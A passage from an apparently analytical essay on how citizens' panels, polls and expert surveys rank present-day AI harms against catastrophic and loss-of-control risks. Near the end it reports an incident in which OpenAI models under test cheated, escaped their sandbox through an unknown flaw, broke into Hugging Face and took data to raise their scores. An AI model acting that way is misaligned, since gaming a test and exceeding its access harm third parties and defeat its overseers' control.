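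Some of what members heard appears in their proposals. After a talk about Swiss initiatives, they asked for lasting funding for AI research and gave as examples EPFL itself and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL researchers helped to build. They may have wanted this anyway, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But if the talk influenced that proposal, the lack of a talk about loss of control may partly explain why no proposal deals with it.

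### Belgium: catastrophe as war

Belgium's foreign ministry convened a panel of 60 citizens for three weekends between February and April 2024, during the country's presidency of the Council of the EU. The organisers sent 16,200 letters to random addresses and drew the members from the 1,170 people who responded, according to the Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). They recruited extra members who were young or from poorer households, and paid each participant €320.

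Members got no briefing on what AI is or which problems it raises. The organisers thought a briefing would impose a framework, and wanted to start from what citizens already thought and felt. The first weekend opened with demonstrations of 15 AI applications, and speakers responded to the points members raised.

Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended all three weekends, doubt that this left members free to frame the subject themselves. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that the demonstrations and a list of suggested books and films framed it instead. The list included the television series *Black Mirror*, a book by the president of Microsoft, and *The Coming Wave*, in which the head of Microsoft AI warns that people may fail to contain the technology. It also included *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer turns on its crew. Members could therefore read or watch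 something about loss of control, but Petit and Oleart do not mention a talk about it.

More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Members worked on ten themes, including health, work, media, climate, defence and security. As a result, very large-scale harm came up mainly in discussions of war. When one member remarked that a session on defence had often referred to Ukraine but not to Israel's use of AI in war, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else, though the expert briefly addressed the point later.

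The panel's nine key messages cover work, education, the economy, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's position in the world, global agreements and human involvement in decisions. Members pointed to existing global agreements on nuclear weapons and landmines and asked for basic rules on AI in armed conflict. A member's poem in the introduction compares AI with the splitting of the atom. But the warning about "losing control" refers to Europe's dependence on AI from elsewhere and to its having little say in what foreign companies build.

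The message on human involvement is the closest any of these panels came to applying one principle to an everyday use and a potentially catastrophic one. In medicine, members wanted a person to make the final decision, because people can be held accountable. In defence, they could accept a decision by a machine if people intervened at the input stage and controlled the data it used. They also wrote that machines, because they have no emotions, might sometimes choose to stay out of a conflict. Members set the stricter rule for medicine, though the weapon might seem to need it more. The panel didn't explain the difference in its text. Members may have trusted armies more than hospitals to supervise their machines, or the speakers on defence may have been persuasive.

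Members did explain some other gaps. They wrote that the economy was too broad a theme for them to reach a fully developed view, and proposed a separate panel on it. They also wrote that they had no chance to discuss human involvement in every sector, so they concentrated on medicine and defence. The thin passages on these subjects therefore reflect a lack of time rather than a lack of interest.

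Petit and Oleart suspect another cause. The organisers told them that members had been very critical of AI in the early sessions, so the speakers for the last weekend were changed to "re-balance" this. Petit and Oleart also counted 14 references to concerns about risk in the texts' opening "observations", while the later "visions" seemed to them to put European competitiveness first. They conclude that the panel served to build support for existing policy.

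The count is weaker evidence than it looks. Members described each problem in the observations, so most of the worries would probably appear there whoever had organised the panel. Alongside calls for investment, the final text also includes suggestions that industry would be unlikely to ask for, such as taxing the profits from AI, exploring a universal basic income and penalising the suppliers of systems that do too little good to justify their environmental impact. Members also insisted that the EU's AI Act should class deepfakes as high risk.

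The change of speakers is harder to dismiss, because it came just before members finalised their messages. Petit and Oleart do not compare drafts from before and after the change, so its effect on the text is unknown.

### Narrower subjects

Some exercises did not cover both kinds of risk, though they sound as if they did. The clearest example is the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, which Baobao Zhang, a professor at Syracuse University, convened with the Center for New Democratic Processes in October 2023, according to Brookings. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes how 40 randomly selected US residents met online over eight days to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and who is responsible for it.

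For this assembly, "high-risk AI" meant AI in administration, health care, search and face recognition, the four uses listed in the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Public Opinion on AI*. The label is reasonable, since a wrong medical decision or a false face recognition match can ruin someone's life. But in that autumn's debate about frontier models, "high risk" might have suggested extinction, which the assembly's term did not cover. Its conclusions about high-risk AI are therefore not evidence of what its members thought about catastrophic risk.

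The Global AI Dialogues had a better method for comparing risks but applied it to a narrow range. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, describes one-day sessions in the second half of 2024 with 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. The sessions lasted six hours, or three and a half in Japan. Organisers approached some participants directly, and others volunteered. The organisers then selected for a mix of ages, genders and knowledge of AI.

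Participants signed up to discuss either generative AI or face processing, and each group picked one of three areas that the researchers had set in advance. For generative AI, these were education, public services and the arts. For face processing, they were policing and public spaces, corporate surveillance, and social interaction. Using cards that described risks from the academic literature, each group mapped the consequences of a scenario, such as the police adopting face processing. Members voted on which consequences mattered most, then judged how likely each was and how much impact it would have.

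None of the panels in London, Lausanne and Brussels is known to have rated likelihood and impact separately in this way. Doing so would have been a good way to compare biased decisions with loss of control. But a group discussing face recognition in policing has little reason to bring up a system that escapes its makers' control. Participants identified several risks of face processing, namely misuse and weak governance, inaccurate results, loss of rights, and economic costs and environmental harm.

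In the Dialogues, participants who had spent the day discussing surveillance and false matches in face processing rated an international AI safety institute among the institutions they would trust most to make AI safe. People can therefore want an international safety body while thinking only about present-day harms, so the London panel's recommendation of a global body can't be taken as a judgment on catastrophic risk either.

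In spring 2026, 99 people met for a day at the Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange. They made proposals on skills, national infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight, according to Data-Driven Innovation's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Catastrophic risk is not among these subjects.

### Why a list of recommendations is not a ranking

A recommendation has to name an action that somebody can take. Training workers is an obvious response to job losses. It is much harder to say what a government should do about a system that might one day resist its operators, and experts disagree about it. A panel could therefore rate that danger as its greatest worry and still make no recommendation about it.

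The format also affected the recommendations. The Swiss assembly was to keep a fixed number of proposals for each issue, so a label for human-made works got about as much space as protecting people who lose their jobs. That doesn't mean members cared equally about the two.

Cutting a long list down to a short one can also remove a risk that many people put first. Suppose that 40 members each name the five most important of eight issues. Sixteen put uncontrolled AI first, and the other 24 leave it out. No other issue is the first choice of more than four members. Uncontrolled AI gets 16 mentions, while the other seven issues share 184, an average of about 26 each. It could easily come last and be dropped, even though at least four times as many members put it first as any other issue. The Swiss working groups decided by discussion, not by counting mentions, but groups looking for five issues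 that most people can accept are also likely to favour those with broad support.

Organisers could clear up much of this by publishing the issues that members dropped, with the votes and the main reasons. An unusual example of such openness is the "AI Risk Inquiry" held over five weeks from late October 2025 by Project Save the World, whose members study serious global issues. It was not a mini-public. Members registered for it and promised to study at home before each discussion, according to Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They were volunteers with an interest in the subject, so their views are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

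*Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (Peace Magazine, 2026) lists the two kinds of risk as separate items. Members asked for legal limits on the water and energy that data centres take from communities, for action on unemployment and for labels showing where online posts come from. They also discussed at length whether developers know enough to keep AI under human control, and urged designers to build systems that defer to people and avoid irreversible actions. They wrote that development would ideally pause until such designs were ready, but did not recommend a pause because they considered it unrealistic when so many important projects already use AI.

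They were just as open about being unable to settle whether companies should publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers. Some members favoured publication because it would take control away from a few companies. The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton had persuaded others that publication could help individuals manipulate dangerous viruses. The group printed both views without recommending either.

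## How the rating question changes the order of the risks

More of the people who filled in the Swiss assembly's questionnaire were concerned about uncontrollable AI than about biased decisions. They may still have thought biased decisions far more likely, because concern is only one of the things people can rate. An organiser can ask at least four questions that sound alike:

- How likely is it?
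- How bad would it be?
- How worried are you about it?
- What should we deal with first?

Evidence could in principle settle how likely and how large a risk is. Ratings of worry describe the person answering, and setting priorities is a decision that depends partly on what anyone can do about each risk. Hoes and Gilardi asked about likelihood and impact separately, and the pairwise votes of 2023 came closest to asking about priority.

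### Two risks that swap places

Suppose a government compares the risk of software wrongly stopping people's benefit payments with the risk of an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, both over the next five years. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Faulty benefits software | Attack on the power grid |
|---|---|---|
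| Chance of happening | 90% | 2% |
| Damage if it happens | $200 million | $50 billion |
| Expected harm | $180 million | $1 billion |
| Expected harm that $10 million of prevention would avoid | $90 million | $50 million |

The software failure is more likely, but a grid attack would be worse and has the higher expected harm. If the government has $10 million to spend, however, the software should come first, because the money would halve the chance of that failure but only cut the chance of a grid attack from 2% to 1.9%.

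The order by expected harm also depends heavily on the probability estimates. If the chance of a grid attack is 0.2% instead of 2%, its expected harm falls to $100 million, below that of the software. Hardly anyone could say with confidence which percentage is right.

The table has no row for worry because no formula produces it. Someone who lives on benefits may worry more about the software, and a hospital manager may worry more about the grid, even if both accept every number in the table.

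### What 272 experts rated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) puts 24 risks on one scale. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers and risk managers from large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

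Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that AI might cause by 2030 through each risk in their own field. "Severe" meant up to a million deaths or a loss of up to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The experts did this once assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures.

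These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI "race" | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
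| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The averages are within 0.05 points of each other, so the order inside the table means very little.

Because the points are probabilities, the average "severity" combines how likely a risk is with how bad it would be if it happened. Expected harm does the same, but severity gives much less weight to disasters, because each step up the scale adds one to the score while the damage can grow a hundredfold. A risk that is certain to cause severe harm scores 4, while one with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe scores 3, even though the expected financial loss is at most $10 billion from the first and at least $50 billion from the second.

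This affects where loss of control ranks. The closest item on the list is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, which is not among the top five. Saeri and colleagues report that pragmatic measures would cut its chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points to 9%, so the figure under business as usual must be about 17%. That is higher than the figure for false information, which did make the top five. In the same answers, then, false information ranks above AI with its own goals on average severity but below it on the chance of catastrophe. The intervals in the table are wide, so neither lead is secure.

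The averages also don't show how the experts were split. Some thought AI with goals of its own was implausible, and others thought it was unlikely but would be rapidly catastrophic if it occurred. An average of 17% could mean that every expert said 17%, or that half said zero and half said 34%. Saeri and colleagues found that disagreement about severity was greatest at the catastrophic end of the scale.

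### Eighteen risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With pragmatic measures in place, five were still above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more.

The experts never estimated the combined chance of a catastrophe, and nobody can calculate it from the published results. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they all described the same catastrophe, it could be as low as the highest single estimate, 21.5%. The true figure is probably somewhere between, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

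The individual estimates may also be too high. People who specialise in a risk and volunteer for a study of it may be more alarmed by it than others are. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but for a far larger catastrophe than the specialists were rating, with around 800 million deaths.

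The experts rated only risks in their own fields, so the severity ranking of the 24 risks combines ratings from different groups. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. If one field attracts more pessimistic people than another, its risk will rank higher for that reason alone.

### Overreliance: 20th by severity, 8th by concern

All the experts, whatever their field, also picked up to three risks they were most concerned would cause harm over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by severity but not by concern.

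These are low percentages for a top five. Nearly three-quarters of the experts did not pick even the most popular risk. If everyone had picked three of the 24 at random, each risk would have got 12.5%.

The biggest mismatch that Saeri and colleagues point out is for overreliance and unsafe use, which ranked 20th by severity but 8th by concern. This category covers people who trust AI too much or become emotionally dependent on it. The researchers suggest that some risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind more easily, or that experts care about something the severity scale does not fully capture.

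The second explanation seems stronger, because the scale listed ten kinds of harm, including deaths, money, infrastructure, the environment, rights and privacy, but not the loss of skills, judgement or friendships. An expert who thought AI would leave millions of people less able to think for themselves had nowhere obvious to record it. Saeri and colleagues make a similar argument about the welfare of AI systems, which was also missing from the scale, and they warn readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant.

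Overreliance was also part of the winning statement in the 2023 wiki survey, where voters chose between goals without estimating damage. So an organiser who wants to know whether people care about overreliance should not ask only about deaths and financial damage.

### When a present-day harm counts as a catastrophe

Five risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe under pragmatic measures: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). Job losses and the energy use of data centres, which are usually on the "present-day" side of the argument, were rated about as likely to be catastrophic as weapons.

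Part of the reason is the financial threshold. One expert on discrimination wrote that the cost of unintentional bias in AI would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year, even with pragmatic measures. At that rate, the total would reach $100 billion in five years, which counts as a catastrophe on this scale even though each biased decision might affect one loan or one job application. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that in a year.

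Organisers who file unemployment under "present-day" and loss of control under "catastrophic" have therefore answered the question of size before participants can.

But the scale's top level also covers very different outcomes, from $100 billion in losses or a million deaths to human extinction. A country can recover from losing $100 billion. So the finding about 18 risks does not show that experts think 18 things might wipe us out, and someone who cares about extinction in particular can learn little from it.

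### Likelihood and impact apart: experts and voters in 2023

An earlier survey, reported in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), did include extinction as a separate item. It polled 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters in October 2023. The team recruited the experts by emailing 8,000 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, so most of the 120 were probably people who build AI rather than specialists in its risks.

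Everyone rated 18 scenarios, ranging from biased decisions and loss of privacy to terrorist attacks and human extinction. The scenarios appeared in random order, and each had one slider from 0% to 100% for its likelihood "in the next decade or two" and another from "negligible" to "catastrophic" for its impact on society.

Experts and voters broadly agreed that existential risks, which here meant an AI dystopia, the collapse of civilisation and extinction, were much less likely than the other risks but would have more impact. These risks would therefore rank near the bottom by likelihood and near the top by impact, and neither ranking would be a mistake.

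Voters rated both the likelihood and the impact of the risks higher than experts did. They saw misuse, such as terrorism, as especially damaging, and thought existential risks more likely than the experts did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether the voters were too alarmed or the experts too relaxed.

Multiplying the two slider ratings to get expected harm would not work well, because the impact slider stops at 100. Suppose someone gives extinction a 5% chance and an impact of 100, and gives weaker privacy protection an 80% chance and an impact of 50. The products are 5 and 40, so privacy appears eight times as important, even though that person may think extinction is a million times worse.

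The wording of some pairs also differs. For bias, the likelihood question was about discrimination and inequality, and the impact question only about inequality.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that a more careful balance of effort across all classes of risk might best ease people's concerns, "effectively nullifying" the debate over near-term and long-term risks. Their results don't support a claim that strong, because respondents said who should manage AI risks and how fast development should go, but not which risks should get more money or attention. Someone who considers extinction unlikely but terrible might want to spend a great deal on preventing it, or nothing at all.

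### Worry in the polls of 2026

Most of the newer public polls ask about worry. Anthropic (2026) published results from a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale.

Job loss came first, with 64% worried. Cognitive dependency, where people can no longer think for themselves, worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. The loss-of-control item, a rogue AI that destroys civilisation, came last. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* gives its figure as 27%, taken from Anthropic's chart.

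Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Someone slightly uneasy about jobs therefore counts as much as someone very worried about rogue AI, so the ranking shows how widespread each worry is but little about how strong it is. The rogue AI item also combines loss of control with its worst possible result. An item about systems that people cannot correct might have ranked higher.

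Support for government action did not simply match how worried people were either. A majority favoured more than a minimal government role in only two of eight areas, privacy and child safety.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Between the two polls, AI agents had broken into another company's systems, which may have frightened people. But most of the gap between 27% and 73% probably comes from how the question was asked, since 70% of voters had already endorsed the statement on extinction in the YouGov poll of July 2023. About seven in ten Americans seem to express concern when a pollster asks directly about human survival, while far fewer pick out that danger from a long list.

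In both polls, Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. The Swiss respondents also put malicious uses well above uncontrollable AI. Because this order has held through several changes of wording, it is a better guide to public opinion than any of the percentages. It doesn't mean that people put present-day harms first, though, because misuse includes terrorism as well as scams.

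Loss of control did better in an international poll by the British research firm Public First, which surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In *AI becomes a top global concern* (GZERO Media, 2026), Zhang and Johnson report that just over a third of respondents ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. The most common fears about AI included job displacement, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors. Zhang and Johnson do not give a percentage for each fear, so the order of the fears is unknown.

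Many respondents in the Public First poll described AI that "takes control". That could mean a violent takeover, or governments gradually leaving their decisions to machines, which one participant feared at the 2023 roundtable with OpenAI. More people will share a fear this broad than will fear the destruction of civilisation. The poll also covered countries such as Nigeria and Vietnam, where people were more optimistic about AI than Americans were.

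The numbers for AI are lower still when people choose among possible causes of extinction. YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that only 9–16% of people in each country picked robots or AI as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53–65% picked nuclear war. The question compares the likelihood of different causes, so someone can believe that nuclear war is the greater danger and still be among the 73% who are concerned about AI.

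### The 3% of AI researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 people who had recently published AI papers, conducted in June and July 2024. About 5% of the 99,516 people invited completed it. Of the respondents, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the research team sorted the answers into categories by hand.

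Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and jobs with 7.1%. Existential risk received 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present these results as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks.

The 3.4% depends a good deal on how the answers were categorized. "Alignment and control", which covers keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, was a separate category with 4.0%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. An answer could belong to up to three categories, so the two together account for between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers. At the upper end they would rank fourth, just above jobs. Wider categories would raise the shares of other worries too, since nearly a quarter of all answers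 mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

A question that allows only one answer also leaves out people's second worries. The Delphi experts could each pick three risks, and 26.8% of them picked the most popular one. If they all used all three picks, that risk received about 9% of the picks, close to the 10.6% for malicious use here. The leading risk looks much more dominant in the Delphi study mainly because people could choose more than one.

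The researchers' own answers changed with the format. When they chose negative effects of AI from a list, the use of people's data without consent was in their top three, along with disinformation and cybercrime. When they had to name one thing unprompted, 4.0% named privacy and 1.1% named training data. They evidently saw the use of data as a problem but seldom as the main one, and some of them may see extinction the same way.

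Researchers' main worries also seem to depend on what they think is likely. Around half thought artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. The survey was done two years before the incident of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds about what is possible.

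In their summary, O'Donovan and colleagues write that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks, and they advise policymakers to work on risks of clear public concern rather than speculate about future ones. But they asked researchers about worry, and did not ask how they would divide a safety budget. A researcher who worries most about misinformation might still want a tenth of that budget to go to preventing extinction.

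### Who exchanged views before answering

The members of the public in these polls, the experts and voters in the 2023 survey, and the AI researchers in 2024 all answered alone, without deliberating. They heard no evidence from speakers and did not discuss the risks with one another.

The Delphi experts came closest to deliberation, because they read each other's reasons between rounds and sometimes argued back. One complained that colleagues were ignoring the users who push AI systems to produce toxic content. Another objected to holding developers responsible for what people do with a general-purpose tool, comparing it to a knife. But they were specialists who exchanged written comments without meeting, and the published rankings do not show whether the exchange changed the order of the risks.

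## Does hearing about catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

An exercise that covers both kinds of risk could change how people see each of them. The distraction hypothesis, central to the 2023 quarrel, includes one claim about people and several about institutions. People who hear about extinction might consider biased decisions less important. Governments and funders, with limited time and money, could neglect bias even if every citizen still cared about it.

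### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation.
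- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders focus their bills on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to reject one of them.

None of the four effects is a change in public opinion. This form of the argument could therefore be sound even if nobody worried less about bias, and no opinion survey can refute it.

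Swoboda and colleagues reject most of this argument. They accept that investment grew, since funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. More money could also pay for work on both kinds of risk. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played the risks down. Against the claim that companies steer the discussion, Google's chief executive publicly called biased pictures from its image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

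They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to another. But they concede that some distraction and some tradeoffs are possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money cleaning the training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

The reply is convincing on causes, since ChatGPT would have attracted investors whatever anyone said about extinction. It is less convincing where Swoboda and colleagues point out that AI ethics organisations still got funding and that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, because funding and interest might both have grown faster without the warnings. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

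### Agendas and laws

The Summit at Bletchley Park is the critics' best example of present harms losing agenda time to catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than local air pollution. The comparison is imperfect because companies sell the same hiring software in many countries, so its biases can cross borders too.

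Newer laws offer better evidence on regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that no law required the disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

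Here, laws that covered only catastrophes left out a smaller but serious incident, much as the distraction hypothesis would predict. But Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, and he blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. If he is right, New York's law has this gap because companies wanted fewer duties, and fear of extinction had little to do with it.

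### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether hearing about catastrophe reduces people's concern about present harms. They ran their experiments on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody could take part twice.

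One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short introductory text. A second group read five about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would not vary between groups.

In the first study, participants rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about the two separately in the second study and used all three questions in the third.

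The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
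| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, putting them on record before collecting the data. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by luck alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

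Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. It did not make them think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, or that immediate harm was less likely. In the first study, they actually rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm after the reading. Across the groups in the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones and that the immediate ones were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally.

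### The result that points the other way

In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The difference was clearly statistically significant before adjustment, but narrowly missed the usual threshold afterward.

We might expect distraction to affect how serious people think present harms are. Someone who has just read about human extinction may well find an unfair loan decision less serious by comparison, without thinking it any less likely.

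But perceived impact rose slightly in the third study. The simple average of the two changes is a fall of about 0.15 points, which is small on a ten-point scale. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half of the participants in the second study were British, while everyone in the third was American. Participants in the second study rated one statement about each type of outcome, and those in the third rated all of them. The drop was probably a fluke, but a small contrast effect on perceived impact is possible.

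In AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. Gilardi adds that public debate should not be "either-or". His advice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the experiments, because nobody in them had to divide time or money between the risks.

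### Why nobody read both kinds of headline

Each group read only one kind of headline so that any difference between groups could be traced to that kind. If a group had read about both extinction and bias, a change in its ratings of bias could have come from either kind of headline.

The design is clean, but it leaves out the situation of a panel member, who hears about both kinds of risk. The two subjects might compete for attention, so that people take in less about each, or the subject people hear about first might change how they understand the next one. The experiments could not detect either effect. Testing for them would take at least two more groups, which would read the same headlines about both kinds of risk in opposite orders.

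The experiments also measured reactions to only a few minutes of reading, and a longer event can change opinion considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation, where the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates rose more among people who knew less about the subject beforehand. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But the questions were about existential risk, so the study doesn't show whether the audience became less concerned about bias or jobs. People who choose to attend such a talk may also be easier to persuade than a group chosen by lottery.

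### Present harms first, catastrophe later

Campaigners have a practical reason to care about the order in which people hear about risks. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious also runs focus groups of battleground-state voters with Syracuse University and NBC News, according to the Institute for Democracy, Journalism and Citizenship's *The 2026 Deciders Focus Groups* (2026). Participants took "dial tests", in which people typically turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about a message as they hear it.

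Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message in four stages:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the break-in at Hugging Face.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI itself as a threat.
4. Government action: six specific policies.

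The firm expected from the start that talking about familiar problems would earn the speaker enough credibility to introduce catastrophic ones. In the first round, on July 28 and 29, this did not work well enough. The script supported its claims about catastrophic risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

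For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the break-in. According to Booth, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and the models tried to cheat. They found an unknown flaw in a service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, broke in and took information that improved their scores.

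Most participants had not heard of the incident, although OpenAI had disclosed it on July 21, a week before the first round. Many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and writes that participants no longer saw the future problems as implausible fearmongering. The account they heard predated the findings in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on August 26.

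It is hard to judge how much of the change was due to the story, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script. The new version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The firm also replaced the claim that AI is "making people dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. The earlier claim was poorly received because users did not think it was true of themselves. Concern about overreliance, which was part of the most popular statement in the 2023 wiki survey, evidently depends a good deal on how the problem is described.

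Engagious does not report the number of participants or any scores, so readers cannot check how large the "sizable" effect was. It also does not name a sponsor. It was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and it calls the optimistic script it also tested the "opposition" script and dismisses most of that script's arguments as weak. These problems do not make the findings wrong.

Engagious began with current problems in both rounds of focus groups and never tried the opposite order, so the comparison shows only that this order was not enough by itself. Engagious also does not report whether participants worried less about jobs or privacy after hearing about catastrophe.

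### Six policies that did not depend on the worry

Participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies must report worrying incidents.
- Companies must have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
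- Citizens get more say in decisions about data centres.

Even people who were not worried about catastrophe wanted a kill switch, which sounds like a remedy for loss of control. This finding is useful to anyone who wants to build support around shared remedies.

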